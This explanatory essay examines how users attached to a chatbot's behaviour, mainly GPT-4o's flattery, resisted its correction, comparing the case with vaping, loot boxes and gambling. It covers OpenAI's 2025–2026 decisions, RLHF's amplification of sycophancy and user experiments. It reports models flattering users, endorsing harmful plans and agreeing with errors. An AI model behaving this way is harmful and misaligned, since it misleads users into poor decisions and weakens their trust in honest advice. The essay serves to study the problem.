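# How users attached to an AI model's behavior resist its correction, compared with vaping, loot boxes and gambling

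## What does it mean for users to form a constituency against a fix?

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

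Chatbots run on language models, which learn to write replies by training on large amounts of text. Training also determines how warm or blunt those replies are and how readily the model agrees with users. Developers sometimes conclude that part of this behavior is harmful and try to remove it. By then, some users may have built their work around that behavior or come to rely on it for comfort, so they lose something when it is corrected. If these users act together and the developer has reason to listen, they become a constituency, much like farmers or pensioners in politics.

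### Sycophancy and the ways of correcting it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for an opinion on her plan to leave her job on Monday and put her savings of $40,000 into a café. She has never worked in one and has not looked at rents. A sycophantic reply would include lavish praise for her courage and an offer to draft her resignation letter. A sound reply could be just as friendly, but it would include a question about the rent and advice to keep her job until she has some figures. The praise in the sycophantic reply is a problem because she would have received it for any plan.

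Users' approval can help produce a behavior and later lead them to oppose its removal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists effects more serious than flattery, including validating users' doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* focuses more on the cause, describing replies that exploit quirks in the people who rate them. Consistent with this, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off.

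A behavior fix is a change meant to remove or reduce a harmful behavior in a model already in public use. Developers have four ways to make such a change.

Retraining changes the model itself. In the process OpenAI describes, engineers first tune a base model on examples of good answers. The model then writes many responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. To reduce sycophancy, engineers change the signals or how much each one counts. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same product name.

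Editing the system prompt is a quicker fix. The system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user, and editing it changes the model's replies without retraining the model. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt late on the Sunday after the April release to reduce the worst of the behavior while it prepared a more thorough fix.

Routing leaves the chosen model in place but sends some messages to a different one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced routing for sensitive conversations, at first to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained after strong reactions from users that the model could switch mid-chat, one message at a time. Users could ask which model was active.

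Replacement substitutes one model for another, which can be older or newer. OpenAI ended the April episode by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Retirement, the withdrawal of a model from a product, can also happen in stages. According to an OpenAI help page, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after other ChatGPT users lost it.

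Replacement is the least targeted of the four, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways at once. This makes the GPT-4o dispute an unclear example of resistance to a fix. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it cited improvements in newer models and the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not list sycophancy as a reason. Users who protested may have been defending the flattery, the prose style, or the right to pick a model.

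### What makes a constituency

A constituency is a group with a shared stake in a decision, some organization, and a means of influencing whoever decides. Many changes annoy customers without creating a constituency, because the customers lack at least one of these.

Users have a shared stake when they all stand to lose from the same decision, even if they would lose different things. Among the GPT-4o protesters, Lai found people who had built the model into their work and people who regarded it as a companion, and restoring the model would have satisfied both. Users are organized when they press the same demand on the same target at about the same time, whether through a hashtag such as #Keep4o or an office with paid lobbyists.

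Influence is the hardest of the three to establish. Users may exert it through subscription money, votes, lawsuits or bad publicity, but a decision that follows a protest can have other causes. The GPT-4o case offers better evidence than most because OpenAI attributed the model's return to feedback from some subscribers to its paid Plus and Pro plans. However, this is the company's account of its own motives, and it does not establish how much the risk of losing revenue mattered.

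### Why a small group can outfight a large one

The standard explanation for how a minority of users could hold up a change that helps everyone else comes from the economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) disputes the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, and one person's effort rarely decides the outcome. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, and if everyone does this, the work never gets done. The problem grows with the size of the group. A later summary, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), calculates that in a group of identical members, each receives a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group if there are ten members, and a millionth if there are a million.

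Suppose a change costs 1,000 people $500 each and gives 10 million people 10 cents each. The losses come to $500,000 and the gains to $1 million, so on a simple sum the change should go ahead. Suppose also that a good letter about the change takes an hour to write, and that people value that hour at $20. A letter of protest is worth writing for someone who stands to lose $500 if it raises the chance of stopping the change by at least four percentage points, because 4% of $500 is $20. A letter of support is never worth writing for someone who stands to gain 10 cents, even if that letter alone would decide the matter. Most of the 10 million won't bother to find out that a decision is being made, so the decision-maker will hear almost entirely from the 1,000.

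One letter among 1,000 probably shifts the odds by far less than the four points in the example. If it shifts them by a tenth of a point, it is worth 50 cents to the person who writes it, and someone who stands to lose from the fix and weighs that against the effort won't write either. By Olson's reasoning, 1,000 people may still be a "latent" group, one too large to act without coercion or "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer journals and insurance. Olson adds that social pressure and social rewards can also get people to contribute, chiefly in small groups and in large ones built out of small ones. He also held that big economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for some other reason. An online forum where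 users trade tips and keep one another company fits that description fairly well, though Olson was writing about unions, farmers and doctors.

Unequal stakes also help a group organize. A member with far more to lose than the rest may find it worthwhile to fund a campaign alone, and the others then benefit without paying. In a dispute over a consumer product, that member is often the seller.

Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for groups held together by affection or faith, and some users attached to a chatbot belong to such a group. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be half a million, far too many to organize out of self-interest alone. But a grieving user doesn't calculate the return on a post, which takes only a minute to write. The theory better explains why nobody campaigns *for*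 a fix. If a corrected model had talked the woman with the café plan out of resigning, she would never have known that a change in training had helped her.

Groups may also get their way without organizing. The political scientist David Truman argued that politicians pay attention even to inactive groups, knowing that these could mobilize if seriously hurt. Olson replied that this claim is hard to test, since one can always say that a silent group wasn't seriously hurt. Lock-in poses the same difficulty. A behavior is locked in when it persists, whatever its merits, because changing it would now do the decision-maker too much harm. If a developer drops a planned fix for fear of a backlash, there is no protest to study. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists as an open question whether pressure to keep paying users has contributed to the release of models with known sycophancy risks,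 and outsiders can rarely answer that. They can, however, distinguish lock-in from delay. GPT-4o's removal was delayed, since the model came back in August 2025 and left ChatGPT's ordinary plans six months later. A behavior also isn't locked in if it persists because users persuaded the developer that the fix was a mistake.

### Leaving, complaining and resisting

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Lai argues that GPT-4o's defenders turned to voice because exit seemed impossible. Many relied on ChatGPT for work or study, and those who had a companion there believed it existed only in GPT-4o. One user wrote of a companion that without the model, "he's not Rui." Few posts in the sample described moving to another service, but Lai collected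 posts with the #Keep4o hashtag, which people who had quietly left would seldom have used.

Reactance is the urge to resist when a freedom is taken away. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, tested for it after the county that includes Miami banned detergents containing phosphates on January 1, 1972. One manufacturer quickly put phosphate-free formulas into all its existing brands, so its customers got a new product under the old name. Customers of slower firms had to change brands. Some weeks later, the 44 women who had switched brands rated phosphate-free detergent 6.1 out of 11 on average for removing stains, compared with 7.4 from the 23 who had not. Of the switchers, 71% thought it was more expensive to use than the old kind, compared with 30% of the others. A few residents hoarded the banned detergent or smuggled it in from neighboring counties.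 The groups were small, and ordinary brand loyalty could account for part of the gap. Even so, the study suggests that retraining a model under its old name may provoke less anger than removing the name from the menu.

Lai found that 51.6% of the GPT-4o posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about rights or choice, compared with 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Expressions of grief showed no similar increase. Only 31 posts used words like "forced," and people who use them may already be thinking about rights, so we cannot conclude from these figures that coercion caused the protest.

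Reactance often fades once a rule is in force. Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, summarizes seven studies by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm of measures such as smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits. In the experiments, half the participants considered a rule that was about to begin, and half were told that it had been in force for a year. The second group objected much less. The researchers think that people dwell on their own losses before a rule arrives and on its public benefits afterwards. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, an abstract of the same work, reports samples of 49,674 for the surveys and 4,629 for the experiments. *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, published in *Psychological Science*, found that participants who believed a restriction was sure to take effect came to see it more favorably and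 to value the lost freedom less. When the restriction seemed less than certain, they saw it less favorably and valued the freedom more. A developer that visibly wavers over a fix may therefore prolong users' resistance to it.

Attachment to a chatbot probably doesn't fade on the same schedule, because a person who loses a companion gets no offsetting benefit such as cleaner air. An average can also hide a few people who keep resisting. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, found supporters still campaigning eight months after GPT-4o's retirement. By then some were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it would remain available outside the company.

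Grassroots action starts with the people affected. Astroturf is a campaign that looks like spontaneous public action but that an interested business organizes or pays for. Campaigns are often a mixture of the two. A trade association may write a letter that a customer signs out of real anger. It helps to know who paid, who chose the words and whether the public could tell. Campaigns to defend a chatbot's behavior lack the usual sponsor, because the seller, which in other industries would fund the defense of its product, is the one changing it.

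### The comparison with consumer products

Flavored vapes, gambling and loot boxes (video game purchases whose contents depend on chance) involve a similar conflict. Customers enjoy something that a regulator or critic considers harmful, and the enjoyment and the harm often have the same source. These disputes are older than those over chatbots, so more of them have ended. Customers do not always resist the change, since people can love a product and want part of it removed. Players, for example, mostly campaigned against loot boxes.

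A company can change its own model overnight, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night. By contrast, legal restrictions on vaping, loot boxes or gambling go through a public procedure, which may include drafts, consultations, votes and court challenges, and each stage gives opponents warning and a chance to object. ChatGPT's users had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement but no formal way to contest it. When OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, users could protest only afterwards, but OpenAI could restore it within days without anyone's permission.

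## Why do users come to prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between replies, so if those people mildly prefer replies that agree with them, the model can develop a strong tendency to agree. Experiments show that users like a chatbot to agree with them, up to a point. There is much less evidence that flattery alone makes people depend on a chatbot or grow attached to it.

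### From raters' choices to a model's behavior

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two replies. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

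P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. Reversing the formula gives the reward gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A.

Suppose the chatbot has only two replies to the woman who wants to put her savings into a café, one praising her plan and one asking about the rent, and is equally likely to give either. If 60% of raters pick the praise, the odds in its favor are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the reward gap is ln(1.5), about 0.41.

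The next step magnifies that gap. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the mathematical solution, each reply's original probability grows in proportion to e^(reward/β), so for two replies:

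new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. The model praises the café plan 98% of the time, so the 40% of raters who preferred the question about rent would rarely see it. With β at 1, the model would have reproduced the raters' 60 to 40 split.

This example assumes that the model has only two possible replies, equally likely at the start, whereas a real model has a vast number. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that no other signal counts against flattery. The result depends heavily on how often the original model praised the plan. If it had done so one time in ten, the final odds would be about 6 to 1 in favor of praise. If it had done so one time in 10,000, the trained model would still almost never praise the plan.

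Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Under light training, the effect depends on how strongly raters prefer agreement to correction, averaged over pairs of replies, so agreement can win most comparisons and still become less likely. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine corrections, but only 5% prefer it to a tenth, excellent correction. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is about −0.11, so training would push the model toward correction.

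They also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers optimized for approval by generating more and more candidate replies and keeping only the best-scoring one, agreement with the error rose on those questions and fell on the others.

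The 60% in the café example is close to the rate in some real data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies for agreeableness in three public collections of human choices. The two replies in each choice were often equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the simplified formula, with the same penalty, 59% would produce odds of between 35 and 40 to 1, and 52% would produce odds of between 2 and 3 to 1.

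Much of this preference was reasonable, because raters often favored agreement when the user was right. The collections differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users of an open website, whereas Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. A developer's choice of raters may therefore affect how much its model flatters. Even if raters favor agreement only when it is deserved, a model trained on many such cases may learn to agree in general.

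Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the message and judges the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. ChatGPT users make this kind of judgment when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and this feedback contributed to the update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

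### How much models flatter, and by whose measure

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

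The first of their three sets of messages held 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The paper says the models' endorsement rate here was 48% higher than the human rate, but its chart shows a gap of 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39%, which puts the models at about 87%. The second set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The third set held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gave slightly different average gaps between models and humans, 50% overall and 47% for everyday advice.

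A model can flatter without endorsing anything. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face," the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. The benchmark covers four behaviors: validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict. On requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. To test for moral side-taking, the study presented each of 1,591 conflicts once from each party's side. In 48% of them, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. This is hard to attribute to a model's moral outlook, since any consistent outlook would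 favor one side.

Different tests of sycophancy can produce opposite rankings. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 70 papers, notes that the SycEval benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while the ELEPHANT benchmark ranks Gemini as the least. SycEval measures whether a model gives up a factual answer when the user objects, and a model can keep its factual answers while still telling people what they want to hear about their quarrels. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviors counted. Most saw unwarranted praise as sycophantic. They were close to neutral about a deferential tone or a reply that mirrors the user's style.

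Whether a behavior fix appears to have worked also depends on the measure. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model still scores as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated users in 94% of replies on ELEPHANT's test, so a developer who looked only at validation would have judged them equally safe. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the mild version finished with the right one 45% of the time and the strong version only 9%.

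### Do people prefer the flattery?

Cheng and colleagues followed their tests of models with three experiments on a total of 2,405 people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. The second, with 801 participants, repeated this but told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The preprint lacked the second experiment and so reported 1,604 participants.

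In the three experiments, people were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behavior after a sycophantic reply. In the live chat, the most realistic of the three, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also felt more strongly that they had been right. Telling them that a machine had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

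The same people thought better of the chatbot that had flattered them. In the first and third experiments, they trusted it 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They did not necessarily know they were being flattered, since many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest." What looks like a taste for flattery may therefore partly be pleasure at a favorable verdict that seemed impartial.

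These results depend heavily on what the flattering chatbot was compared with. In the eight-round live chat, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The experiment shows that users prefer support to condemnation, but a developer correcting a sycophantic model would normally aim for something between the two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition.

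Naveed and Fain made a fairer comparison. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. These were the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version, and an "objective" version told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful. Participants' average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 4.41 with the ordinary model and 3.76 with the objective version. They also found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. The study couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, so the objective version may have scored lower because it sounded curt.

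Extra flattery can put people off. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices, sometimes after consulting a chatbot. Participants found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The economists also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that models had become more sycophantic over time. They suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want.

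Investment choices are less personal than a quarrel with a friend, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. Together, the experiments suggest that users have a preferred level of agreement and that current models are close to it. If so, a developer would gain little by adding flattery but would risk complaints by removing some.

An average preference also hides sharp disagreement between users. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants complained of "pandering" or compared the chatbot to a "yes man." Others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable support from people around them, and a blunter chatbot would take away something they could not easily replace.

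### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Most of these experiments lasted a single sitting. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports one that lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. The people with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do harm.

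Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to turn to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for them than for people with the neutral chatbot. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of this difference, but feeling more certain did not explain it.

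The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social contact, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although its members spent no less time with other people. The researchers think the chatbot changed the standard by which members judged that contact, since they felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. They felt better after their conversations than the other groups, but the study found no difference in general emotional well-being. All of these effects were small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory, so that result needs repeating.

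A separate group of 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of styles would therefore leave many of them with the flattering one, although 45% in this study chose another.

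### Liking, depending and being attached

Research and news reports often fail to distinguish between liking a chatbot's replies, depending on the chatbot and being attached to it, though each can occur without the others. The woman with the café plan likes a reply if she enjoys it or rates it highly. She depends on the chatbot if she has come to need it, perhaps because she consults it before every decision and has stopped asking her sister. She is attached to it if she has given it a name, built up a history with it and would refuse an equally agreeable substitute.

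The evidence is strongest for liking, which raters' choices also feed into training. Dependence is harder to establish. Cheng and colleagues put the word in their title, but their finding is based on people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again, which is closer to liking. Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to showing dependence because they measured a shift in where people would take their problems. But they recorded only inclinations and did not take the chatbot away to see how people managed without it.

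None of these experiments tested attachment to a partner. In the three-week study, the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations, so participants could not build a shared history with it. They still felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by. Commercial chatbots increasingly remember their users, which may also increase flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Memory might therefore strengthen both the flattery and the user's bond with the chatbot, which would make it hard for the user to say which mattered more.

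These conditions give people different reasons to resist a behavior fix. Someone who only likes the replies loses a little pleasure and, by Olson's reasoning, has hardly any reason to campaign against the fix. People who depend on a model or are attached to an AI partner stand to lose far more, and both count as attached users. Flattery need not be the cause of either. A programmer may depend on a blunt model, and people may love a companion for its jokes. The user who said of a companion, "he's not Rui," was objecting to a substitute. A new model that flattered just as much might satisfy someone who had liked the old replies, but someone who missed Rui would still see it as a different companion.

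## What did OpenAI do when users fought for GPT-4o?

OpenAI reversed three decisions in 2025 under pressure from users. It withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April, brought back GPT-4o in August, and in September kept an old voice mode it had planned to retire. In 2026 it retired GPT-4o despite a petition, and it has since retired several other models.

### Users against flattery, April 2025

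The April update reached users on the 24th and 25th. Its entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* began with improvements to when the model saved memories and how well it solved technical problems. OpenAI expected the change in the model's manner to be subtle, so it made no special announcement.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of questions, covered math, coding, chat and personality. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they could miss a chatbot that encouraged an ordinary user's bad decision about something else.

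OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also one of the new training signals, so the test partly measured what training had rewarded. Users also rate replies before they see the consequences. The woman with the café plan would click thumbs-up the day the chatbot praised her, months before she found out whether the café could pay its rent.

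An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If the update led one user in 1,000 to make a disastrous decision, the test scores would barely change, but that would be 500,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

Expert testers also spend time talking to each new model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI later said it was wrong to launch despite the testers' doubts, and committed to letting personality problems block future launches even when A/B test results look good.

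Users began complaining almost at once, and in this case they wanted the model fixed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including replies that supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It thanked the users who had spoken up but has not said how much weight it gave their complaints.

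Users liked the update in testing but objected to it a few days later. A tester sees only their own conversations, in which praise can pass for a considered opinion. Once the update was public, people could post their replies and see that the model was praising everybody. The update had been out for less than a week, so few people could have come to depend on it, and the rollback returned them to a version they already knew. The GPT-4o that users fought for in August did not include the April update.

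### Five days in August 2025

On Thursday, August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison, who quoted the release notes on his weblog, was surprised that OpenAI removed the old models without a period of overlap. Old conversations reopened in whichever version of GPT-5 OpenAI considered closest. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a user reported that customer support had promised in writing in June that no existing models would disappear.

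OpenAI presented the change as a simplification. The August 7 entry in its product changelog, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*, describes GPT-5 as a single system that switches automatically between quick replies and longer reasoning, so users would no longer have to pick a model.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from the same two groups that Lai later found among the protesters. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. People felt this way about other models too. Five days before GPT-5 launched, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, an older model whose withdrawal Anthropic had announced two months ahead.

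Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI gave in because they date different events. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Friday, August 8, one day after GPT-4o's removal, that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using the model. Platformer dates the announcement to Sunday, August 10. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models In Updated GPT-5* (2025) reports that Plus subscribers got access over that weekend, but according to the forum timeline, GPT-4o appeared in only some accounts on August 8 and 9, behind an option to show older models, then disappeared. OpenAI's log shows that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users on Tuesday, August 12, five days after its removal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* confirms that they no longer had to change a setting to see it.

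Windows Central's *OpenAI Brings Back GPT-4o for Paid Users* (2025) points out that free users did not get the model back. OpenAI restored it only for paying customers, who could cancel their subscriptions. GPT-4o had been the default for most people before the launch, so the great majority of those who lost it in August lost it permanently.

Altman's apology was narrow too. He said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work, which left OpenAI free to remove them gradually. He promised of GPT-4o, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but did not say how much. According to Windows Central, he had also said that OpenAI would watch the situation before deciding how long to keep offering older models. OpenAI had set no fixed term for legacy access, though some users took the restoration to be permanent.

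On August 15, OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start." According to Search Engine Journal, the company wanted a personality warmer than the one it had launched, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o." OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy compared with the version a week earlier. Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate, though, because "Good question" is unwarranted praise when the question is poor.

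### What OpenAI would not give back

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. People who were paying to keep GPT-4o could then get answers from another model when they most wanted the familiar one. Users objected, but OpenAI continued the routing.

OpenAI did change which model answered users in distress. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, with guidance from mental health experts, and reported that the model now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning version did. From then on, distressed users who had selected a model without reasoning would go to GPT-5 Instant. They would get faster replies, but the change didn't address the objection that the replies no longer came from GPT-4o.

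Later that month OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world to its Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The section discourages replies that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, including when the user sees it as a companion. OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to subscribers when it added these rules, which discourage some of what they valued in the model.

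A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from its quick model to its reasoning model for hard questions and let them choose for themselves. It kept the power to switch models for safety, which shows that it ranked safety above question difficulty as a reason for routing.

OpenAI handled the voice mode differently. When it launched GPT-5, it also announced that it would retire Standard Voice, the older way of talking aloud to ChatGPT, after 30 days. On September 9, a few days past that deadline, it wrote that it had heard Standard Voice was "special to some folks" and would keep it available while it dealt with their complaints about the replacement, Advanced Voice. OpenAI gave no safety reason for retiring Standard Voice, so keeping it meant only a delay and some extra maintenance.

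### The retirement of February 2026

Over the following months, OpenAI made its new models more like what GPT-4o's defenders had asked for. It released a more conversational model, GPT-5.1, in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. On January 22, 2026, it adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant again to make it more conversational and better at matching its tone to the context.

A week later, on January 29, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It argued that the newer models now met those needs, that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and that having fewer old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating. OpenAI also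 planned to retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini that day, along with the original GPT-5, whose retirement it had announced earlier.

The notice was short by OpenAI's own standards. When GPT-5.1 came out, the company gave users of GPT-5 three months to compare the two and switch. Users of GPT-4o, the one model for which Altman had promised plenty of notice, got 15 days. They had not known the date before then, though OpenAI could reply that they had known since August that the model was unlikely to last. After the August backlash, Platformer had argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models.

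More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on the date it had announced. That same week, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to sound more measured and grounded, which doesn't seem to have been an attempt to win over the petitioners. At the time, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to programmers through its API, which lets outside software use the company's models.

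It is unclear how many people lost GPT-4o on February 13. News reports estimated 800,000 by multiplying OpenAI's figure, 0.1% of users a day, by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. That estimate may be too high or too low because it applies a daily percentage to a weekly total. If 400 million people opened ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000. But someone who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would be missing from the count on the other six days, so the number who used it at some point in a week could be well above the daily figure.

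The 0.1% figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users had lost that option in August. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The petitioners were still few. Even if all 20,000 signatures came from current GPT-4o users, they would represent 5% of 400,000 people.

### The retirements that followed

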